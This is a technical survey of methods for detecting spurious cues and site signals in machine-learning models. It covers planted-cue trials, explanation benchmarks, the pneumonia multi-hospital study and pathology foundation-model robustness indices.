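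For each pattern that passes, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. "She never left the house" might become "She stayed in the house the whole time". The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the right answer is unchanged. If the edit clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, UNMASK counts the pattern as a cue that the classifier uses.

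The statistical stage selected ten patterns, mostly cues that researchers already knew, such as negation and words shared by the two sentences. The edits showed that BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, and that RoBERTa, a stronger version from 2019, relied on six. RoBERTa did not use three cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. One pattern raised the odds of contradiction tenfold in the data, but neither model used it. A team that audited only the data would have reported the same ten cues for both models.

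Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on film reviews, where words like "great" are real evidence of a positive label. None of the 13 patterns they could test passed the final stage. This suggests that the edits don't flag every word that correlates with a label, although the evidence comes from a single training run of one model per data set. On online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight identity groups that the data set's makers had marked by hand, but missed "male" and "female".

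In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, only 94 kept the right answer. A rewrite can also change the style or length of a sentence along with the pattern. When a sentence contains several suspected patterns, UNMASK removes them together by default, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. When a stricter version removed one pattern at a time from the online comments, nine of the ten cues still held for BERT.

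UNMASK can only find cues that can be expressed in a line of code, which usually rules out general topics and writing styles. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search stage on sets of preferred and rejected chatbot answers and found that longer answers and apologetic refusals went with particular labels. In one subset, about following precise instructions, the search kept none of 95 candidate patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether that subset had no surface cues or only cues that the code could not express.

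## Planting a known cue to test whether a check works

If a check finds no spurious cue in a real model, the model may be sound or the check may have missed a cue. Planting a known cue tests whether the check can find one. A team adds a tag, a stripe or a background blur to the training images of one class, trains a model on the altered data and confirms that the model relies on the cue. The team then runs the check, or gives the model to a reviewer who doesn't know about the cue. Running the check on a second model, trained on unaltered data, shows how often it raises a false alarm.

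The confirmation step is necessary because models don't always learn a planted cue. For example, the dog model in the audio experiments by Bolaños and colleagues did not learn to rely on the clock.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes two signs that a model relies on a planted cue. The researchers pasted a patch onto 0%, 5%, 85% or 95% of the dog pictures in a training set. As the share rose, the model increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs and became worse at recognising dogs without it.

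### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure the first of these signs with a spurious score. For a cue that goes with class j, they take inputs that lack the cue and calculate

spurious score = P(model predicts j with the cue added | model did not predict j without it)

Suppose a team has 400 hand X-rays without a tag, and the tag is associated with the class "pre-puberty". The model already puts 100 of them in that class, so they can't switch to it and the team leaves them out. Adding the tag changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 270 of the other 300, which gives a score of 270/300 = 0.90.

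Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 for one of their cues, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for all of their cues and classes. If only 120 of the 300 X-rays had switched, the score would be 0.40 and the model would be neither. Their results therefore apply to models that depend on a cue almost completely or hardly at all. A model they call normal may still rely on a natural cue that nobody tested.

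A team can also calculate the score outside experiments, for its own model and any cue it suspects, as long as it can add the cue realistically. The tag model from region A would score 1 and the lung sign model would score 0. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a cue can affect every patient and still score low. For example, a cue that raises the predicted probability of disease by ten percentage points changes the classification only in cases that were already close to the threshold.

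### Three cues and three kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays labelled with one of five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues they planted were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They tested heatmaps, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank training images by how much each affects the model's error on a given test image.

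They made the heatmaps in four ways, all based on how the output responds to small changes in the pixels, and compared them in pairs:

- **Known cue:** the spurious model's heatmap of an image with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. High similarity is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the spurious and normal models' heatmaps of images without the cue. High similarity is bad, because nothing would alert a reviewer who has only such images.
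- **False alarm:** the two models' heatmaps of images with the cue. High similarity is bad, because the normal model ignores the cue. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

The similarity measure equals 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of values across the three data sets. It lists Guided Backpropagation separately because its results differ from those of the other three heatmap methods.

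| Comparison | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown cue | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| False alarm, against ideal | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | Not given | Not given |

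Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can reveal a visible cue if the reviewer knows to look at an image that contains it, but not if the cue is unknown. The table doesn't support the second part for three of the four methods. Those methods' unknown-cue values for the tag are 0.32 to 0.42, which is roughly weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the spurious model's heatmaps differed from the normal model's even on images without a tag.

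The table doesn't report how similar two normal models are to each other, which a reviewer would need to know to interpret that difference. If two normal models trained from different random starting points also score about 0.37, the difference has nothing to do with the tag, but if they score 0.9, it is a clear warning. The researchers trained five models for each condition, so they could have measured this. A reviewer would also need a normal model for comparison, and a release team rarely has one.

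The unknown-cue comparison is also stricter than most real reviews, because an internal test set would normally contain tagged images and a reviewer might come across one by chance.

The evidence on false alarms is stronger. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal tag-only heatmap for the normal model, but only 0.71 for the spurious model. A reviewer judging by the tag would have suspected the wrong model. Across all methods and data sets, the spurious model scored at most 0.21 higher than the normal model on this measure. Adebayo and colleagues also argue that heatmaps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a faulty model, because the false-alarm values exceed the unknown-cue values. But a low unknown-cue value is a good result, so that comparison doesn't support the claim.

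The heatmaps did badly on the blur even when the cue was known. An appendix table for the hand X-rays makes this result less certain, because it lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same known-cue comparison.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them in the list of concepts to test, but didn't detect the blur. When the list contained only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, its scores for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. The researchers also tried a version of TCAV that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

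Given a tagged test image, influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top if the model relied on the tag, so a reviewer who started from a tagged image could notice the pattern. But more of the top-ranked training images also came from the test image's own class, which is usually a sign of a good model, so a reviewer who didn't know about the tag might have trusted the spurious model more.

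### A study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue, and the blinded group did not. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad is one of the four heatmap methods. The table shows the median ratings.

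| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Spurious model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led blinded participants to reject the spurious model conclusively. Among informed participants, only those given TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

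The explanations still had some effect on blinded participants. The median rating for the spurious model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. With influence functions, the lower rating probably reflected general doubt, since the normal model also got a 3. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the normal model still got a 4, so participants seem to have noticed something about the spurious model. A median of 3 would not stop a release, but it might lead a team to investigate further if the team's rules required that.

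### Signals that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown cue even if people don't see it. They replaced the human reviewer with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of these models to predict whether an explanation came from a model that relied on the cue. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, where chance is 50%.

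The name comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious models and those of normal models. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The researchers report accuracy instead because real classifiers were usually too far from ideal for the formula to hold.

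The experiments used two data sets of simple shapes. The planted cue was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. The ranges in the table cover all three cues.

| Explanation | Score on dSprites | Score on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier identified spurious models from heatmaps with at least 98% accuracy, even when the images lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could have used to identify the spurious models.

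They also tested the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used for heatmaps. On the unknown-cue comparison, a made-up method that always gave the ideal heatmap scored 0.991, and one that produced random noise scored 0.996. On their own measure, the ideal method scored 82% and the noise scored 51%. This supports the suspicion that the earlier similarity values are hard to interpret without a baseline.

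The two studies are compatible, since one tested what people notice and the other tested what information is present. But a release team can't easily use that information, because the classifier needed 140 models whose status was known, and each cue had its own set of models. A classifier trained on the stripe models might not detect a model that relies on a hospital tag.

### Later trials

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted a tag, bright lines or a dark corner in chest X-rays. They counted only images where adding the cue changed the model's answer, so the model was known to rely on the cue in each one. They then measured the share of the cue's pixels that ranked in the top 10% of the heatmap. SHAP, a standard implementation of Shapley values, found tags very well but had trouble with the lines. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether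 or not the model relied on the cue, which is consistent with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

The best all-round method was Attri-Net, an image model with built-in explanations. It also produces a model-level picture of the features it uses to detect each disease. In *Attri-Net* (2024), the researchers stamped "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and the words were clearly visible in the model's picture for that disease. A reviewer would not have to choose a tagged X-ray first, which avoids the main difficulty when the cue is unknown. However, no one tested this with blinded reviewers.

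*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) shows why a trial needs a model trained without the planted cue. The researchers added coughs to recordings used to train an emotion recognition model, and the explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. But the explanation of a model trained on the original recordings also gave some weight to a cough. Those recordings probably contained few coughs, so the sound may have affected the model's output without being a learned cue.

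Other methods generate images that make the model give a particular answer, so they don't need a data set that contains the cue. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image model and showed 1,000 people the images that nine such methods produced. Participants picked the true trigger from eight options, a list that a real reviewer would not have. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. None of the methods led to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

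Automated agents can now run the whole investigation. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 image models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds that aren't on a beach. Their agent proposes a cue, generates images with and without it, and tries again if the model's scores don't match its prediction. It did less well on weak or counterintuitive dependencies. It found both cues in four of five models that needed two cues together, but in only one of five that accepted either cue, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The agent also reported that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, a dependency nobody had planted. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current agents may do better.

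How a team presents the evidence can also affect the result. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, slightly lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone passes.

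No participant fully identified the rule. Those who saw the most material, including accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's features and similar candidates, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They were also less likely to mention problems with race or gender. The material was all accurate, but the researchers deliberately left out anything that would reveal the rule, such as feature importance. The result is therefore a reason to avoid padding review documents, but not evidence against the methods in general. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), stating the size and direction of each feature's effect improved people's understanding by 0.68 standard deviations and made them slightly more aware of bias and slightly less trusting.

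### Which of two features a model learns

A model may rely on either the planted cue or the real evidence. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that a shortcut can be defined only by comparing two features, such as the colour and the shape of a digit. It measures the bias towards one of them as half the difference between the model's scores for the two.

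Researchers have measured such preferences in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They trained it to separate Spanish code from English prose, so that language and type of text were equally good predictors. When they gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength rating, much like a chess rating. The model sorted by the higher-rated feature in 92.4% of the pairs they had left out when calculating the ratings. Language and a spelling that replaces letters with digits were among the strongest features, while lying and harmful advice were among the weakest.

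For a linear classifier on the model's activations, there is a simple explanation. Let u be the average change in activations when the first feature is switched on, and v the change for the second. Training examples have both features or neither, so the classifier learns the direction u + v. An input with only the first feature lies (u − v)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, and its score is

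(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2

The score is positive if u is longer than v, so the classifier follows whichever feature changes the activations more. If u has length 3 and v has length 2, the score is 2.5 in favour of the first feature. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, only partly follows this rule, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings of the features.

In a planted-cue trial, the model is likely to learn a striking cue, but such a cue may also be unusually easy to find. If the cue is subtle, the model may rely on the real evidence instead. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model used, so a team should measure the spurious score of every model it trains.

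### Running a blind trial before release

A release team can use the same design to test its own review. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends two stages. The first is an automatic test of whether the explanations respond to planted correlations. The second gives data scientists several models and scores them on whether they can tell which ones use a spurious cue. A blind trial of the second kind could work like this:

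1. An organiser who is not a reviewer makes ten copies of the training set and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to plant a cue. The cues should be ones that could plausibly occur, such as a ward label or a scanner's border.
2. The team trains a model on each copy with its usual settings.
3. The organiser calculates the spurious score of each model for every planted cue and sets aside any model that did not turn out as intended.
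4. The reviewers carry out the planned review in the planned time, without knowing which models have a cue. For each model they write down whether it relies on one, and which.
5. The organiser counts the cues they found, the ones they missed and the false alarms.

The reviewers' images should contain the cue as often as an internal test set would. The organiser should also vary how closely the cue follows the label. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses a cue that matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. It then tests the models on images where the cue matches the class 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

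If the team lacks the computing time to train ten models, it can plant several cues in one. Casper and colleagues added all 12 of their triggers to an existing model by training it for two more passes through the training data, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points. This approach leaves no clean models for counting false alarms unless the team includes some.

Testing ten models gives only a rough estimate of how well the check works. A reviewer who guesses has a 5.5% chance of classifying at least eight of them correctly. If all ten models have a planted cue and the reviewers find every one, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The reviewers also know they are in a trial, so they will probably look harder than in an ordinary review.

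A failed trial is easier to interpret than a successful one. Reviewers who miss an obvious tag in a model that relies on it completely will probably miss fainter cues too. A successful trial shows that the review can find cues of that kind and strength, but planted cues tend to be simpler than natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults, because models learn them so strongly. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, clustering heatmaps worked on synthetic squares but not on a natural colour cast in cancer slides. Lee and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders show promise mainly when the spurious features are simple.

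Some apparent false alarms in a trial may be correct, because the original training data may contain natural cues. If reviewers report a cue that nobody planted, the organiser can add it to some ordinary inputs and calculate its spurious score. Other faults, such as the asthma rule, are hard to plant. A reviewer who finds every hospital tag may still accept that rule, because asthma is a legitimate medical feature.

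## Testing whether a model encodes where a case came from

Many spurious cues work by revealing where a case came from. A hospital tag, a scanner's noise pattern and a laboratory's shade of stain are unrelated to disease, but each can identify a hospital, and some hospitals have far more sick patients than others. A site probe tests whether a model's internal representation contains information about where a case came from. Reviewers don't have to name the cue first, so a probe can detect differences they would never notice.

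### How a site probe works

The team needs access to the model's activations and a set of cases labelled by region. It then takes these steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes during the test.
2. Run cases from every region through it and save the activations from one layer, usually the last one before the output.
3. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to name the region from the activations.
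4. Measure its accuracy on patients who were not in its training data.
5. Train the same kind of classifier to predict the real label from the same activations, and compare the two accuracies.

Guessing at random among five hospitals gives an accuracy of 20%. But if one hospital supplied 60% of the cases, always naming that hospital gives 60%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each hospital, is 20% for both strategies.

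A probe can also do better than chance at predicting the hospital from disease status alone if disease rates differ between hospitals. Suppose 34.2% of patients at one hospital are sick and 1.2% at another, and the representation encodes only whether the patient is sick. With equal numbers from each hospital, a probe that assigns every sick patient to the first and every healthy patient to the second is right 66.5% of the time. Running the probe separately on sick and healthy patients removes this effect.

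A probe can also miss a cue that the model relies on completely. The explanation-shift test missed the hospital tag because the tag is equally common in regions A and B. A probe for the region would miss it for the same reason, but a probe for the ward within region A would find it. Probing for wards, scanners and years as well as hospitals is therefore worthwhile.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

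The best-known study of this problem is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

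The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives the AUC of each on new patients.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model scored 0.931 on its internal test and 0.815 in Indiana. This drop doesn't show a failure to transfer, because the pooled model did at least as well in Indiana as the other two models, and about as well there as at Mount Sinai. The 0.931 is misleading. On the same test images, the model scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital can't help to rank one patient above another.

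Knowing the hospital helps a great deal when the test set mixes patients from Mount Sinai and NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its score has only two values, so its AUC is the average of the share of pneumonia cases that get the higher value and the share of other cases that get the lower one. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from NIH, so the AUC should be close to 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

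The researchers then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image especially influenced its predictions, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

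The researchers trained all of this network to recognise hospitals, so it was not strictly a site probe. Its results show that the X-rays contain information about which hospital they came from, but not how much of that information the pneumonia model kept.

A second network identified whether images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department without a single error in 6,254 images. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so even a model for use in one hospital could use these image differences to predict pneumonia.

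### Changing only the disease rate

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets from the same two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of all its patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The third column gives the result of the two-share calculation above for each set.

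| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the disease was equally common at the hospitals, the internal score almost matched the score in Indiana. As the disease rates moved apart in either direction, the internal score rose and the score in Indiana did not. The hospitals, the scanners and the number of patients stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the models used the hospital as a stand-in for the disease.

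It is less certain that the models became worse in Indiana. All four unequal sets gave lower scores there than the equal one, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730).

Part of the original difference in rates may have come from labelling rather than disease. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, but its labelling program also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. A model that recognises the hospital can learn such labelling differences along with the disease rate.

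### The robustness index

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and each laboratory cuts, stains and scans them a little differently. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. They feed it small patches of a slide and train their own classifier on the resulting activations. If the foundation model strongly encodes which hospital a slide came from, every classifier built on it can use that information.

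de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a measure of whether biology or the medical centre matters more to how a model arranges images. For every patch, they find the 50 patches with the most similar activations. Then they calculate

robustness index = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same centre

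adding up each count over all patches before dividing. Suppose one patch has these 50 neighbours:

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 20 | 10 |
| Other cancer type | 15 | 5 |

For a single patch with 30 neighbours of the same cancer type and 35 from the same centre, the index would be 30/35, or 0.86. A value below 1 means that the centre has more influence than the cancer type.

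De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score they report for a foundation model is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. Logistic regression trained on Phikon-v2's activations predicted the correct centre for 99.3% of patches and the correct cancer type for 83%. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 25% of the time on either task, so the two accuracies can be compared directly.

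The index needs to be read together with accuracy on the real task. In this data set, two randomly chosen patches have about a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. A model that arranged patches at random would therefore score about 1, higher than nine of the ten foundation models. In a data set with two equally sized classes and ten equally sized centres, it would score 5.

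### PathoROB and the new definition

Some of the same researchers later built PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 centres and 28 biological classes. It uses a different formula under the same name, which *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives as

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. The example patch has 10 SO and 15 OS neighbours, so it scores 10/25, or 0.40, instead of 0.86. The new formula leaves out neighbours that share both class and centre, because they don't show whether class or centre brought them close. The old formula counts them in both the numerator and the denominator, which pushes the result towards 1.

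A reader comparing published scores needs to know which formula each study used. A score of 0.86 is poor on the old scale but good on the new one, where the point of balance is 0.5. The number of neighbours also varies between studies. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used the original kind of index with 25 neighbours instead of 50.

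The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, which helped to develop PathoROB, reports that all 20 models in the benchmark study had robustness deficits. The hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that it had associated with healthy tissue.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in the new index too. A patch contributes nothing to the score if it has no SO neighbours (same diagnosis, different centre) or OS neighbours (different diagnosis, same centre). On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node images, only 10–46% of patches contributed, depending on the model, so the index compares models on different patches. Their alternative widens the search until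 it includes five neighbours of each kind, then compares their average distances from the patch. This gives every patch its own score, which is negative if the OS neighbours are closer.

The table shows four of the 20 models tested on Camelyon. The accuracies are balanced accuracies of nearest-neighbour probes, and the last column is the share of patches whose score was zero or negative.

| Model | Tumour or normal | Centre | PathoROB index | Patches dominated by centre |
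|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 12.9% |
| H-optimus-0 | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.659 | 31.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 93.2% |

The other columns show that the four models differ greatly in how much the centre competes with the diagnosis, but a team that saw only the probe results might conclude that they all have the same problem. The probe still ranks models well. Across all 20, higher accuracy on the centre almost always went with a lower index (a rank correlation of −0.95). But the differences in accuracy are easy to overlook because they fall within the last few percentage points.

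### Repairing the representation

Several groups tried in 2026 to make existing foundation models less sensitive to which laboratory a sample came from. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index on Camelyon rose from 0.019 to 0.702. Before fine-tuning, its activations clustered partly by medical centre and not by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters matched the presence of cancer rather than the centre, even though none of Camelyon's five centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning.

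Average performance on slide-level tasks improved for all ten models, which is encouraging because removing site information could also have removed useful biological information. But the repair worked unevenly, and Phikon, the predecessor of Phikon-v2, reached only 0.244 on Camelyon. The preprint doesn't describe the training method, so other teams can't repeat it on their own models.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a method called SPECTRA. The model trains on images of the same tissue with different stains and scanners. Given a patch from one combination of stain and scanner, it has to pick out the matching location among 900 patches from another combination. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so the model can't use either to find the match and has to rely on the tissue.

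SPECTRA raised the index of all seven models in the study by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are probably slightly too high because the researchers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. Slide classification also improved for every model on a separate benchmark that wasn't used for that choice, but the predicted probabilities became less reliable for several models. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small add-on with strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

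These tests do not replace checking the finished diagnostic model. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index describes the representation and does not directly measure how well a particular classifier performs in a new laboratory.

### Traces of the camera

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) showed that general-purpose image models arrange photographs partly by camera model and by settings such as JPEG compression. People usually can't see the differences these make to an image.

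In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to the training data. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so signs of the lens help to predict the subject. To test this explanation, they recompressed the ImageNet training pictures with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and varied how strongly the settings correlated with the image's class.

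When the compression setting was unrelated to the class, a probe could barely identify it from the trained model's activations. The probe did better as the link between them grew stronger, and once the link was strong, the model became worse at recognising ordinary pictures. The probe also got better at telling which make of camera took a picture and whether someone had resized it, although the researchers had manipulated only the compression.

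The result can depend on which layer a team probes. In a model trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the traces were easy to read after the early layers and faded in the deeper ones. In a model trained with a strong link, they grew clearer up to the last block. A high score in an early layer may therefore reflect information that the model later discards.

Stojnić and colleagues also measure how much the traces interfere with the task. They classify each test picture twice by its nearest neighbours. The first time, pictures of the right class share its JPEG setting and all others have a different one. The second time, pictures of the right class have a different setting and all others share it. The interference is the drop in accuracy between the two, so a fall from 80% to 70% would be 10 percentage points. The drop would be zero for a model that encodes the setting but doesn't use it when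 comparing subjects.

### Encoding is not the same as use

A simple model shows why a successful probe doesn't prove that the output depends on the site. Suppose the last layer has two activations, a₁ for the lung sign and a₂ for the hospital, which is 0 for one hospital and 1 for the other. The model's output is the log-odds of disease:

h = 3a₁ + wa₂

A probe can identify the hospital from a₂ with perfect accuracy whatever the value of w. If w is 0, the output doesn't depend on the hospital. If w is 2, being at the second hospital multiplies the predicted odds of disease by e², or about 7.4. In a foundation model, w doesn't exist until someone trains a classifier on top, and its value will depend largely on how strongly hospital and disease are correlated in the classifier's training data.

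The model that most strongly encodes where a case came from can also be the one that transfers best. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven foundation models on patches from nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient. Probes identified the slide with 81–90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, encoded the slide most strongly, at 90.3%. It also graded cancer most accurately on a slide left out of the training data, at 59.7%, compared with 47–52% for the others. A team that chose the model with the weakest slide signature would therefore have rejected HistoEncoder.

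The comparison is limited because HistoEncoder received larger patches than the other models and the test used only nine slides, all from one institution. Some differences between slides also reflect real differences between patients' tumours, so a model that described tumours in more detail could make both the grade and the slide easier to recognise.

A model can also use information about a hospital legitimately. A doctor at Mount Sinai would be right to suspect pneumonia more often than a doctor at NIH, and a model for use only at those two hospitals could reasonably give different probabilities at each. The difference becomes a fault when the model is used at a hospital whose disease rate it hasn't learned, or when a hospital replaces its scanner and the model misidentifies the hospital. Low-level traces are also useful for some tasks. Stojnić and colleagues found that models more sensitive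 to them were better at detecting AI-generated images.

### Finding out whether the output uses the site

The easiest follow-up is to calculate the AUC within each hospital as well as across all hospitals. For the pooled pneumonia model, this alone would have shown AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within hospitals, compared with 0.931 for the pooled data. The team can also compare the average score of healthy patients at each hospital, and then do the same for sick patients. If healthy patients at one hospital get much higher scores, either the model is using the hospital to predict pneumonia or those patients look more ill. A doctor can check some of the images to find out which.

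De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. When the vote was wrong, they counted how many of the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class came from the same centre as the patch. They restricted this test to two cancer types that each had data from all five centres, so a fifth of those neighbours should share the patch's centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify patches that failed in this way, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to methods based on neighbours.

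A more direct test is to remove the site's direction from the representation, as Delzer and Bender did for other cues, and see what happens to the output. If v is a direction of length 1 that separates the sites, the team replaces each case's activations a with

a′ = a − (a · v)v

so that every case has the value zero along v. If the predictions barely change, the model makes little use of that direction. The team should then train a new probe on a′, because the site may still be readable from other directions.

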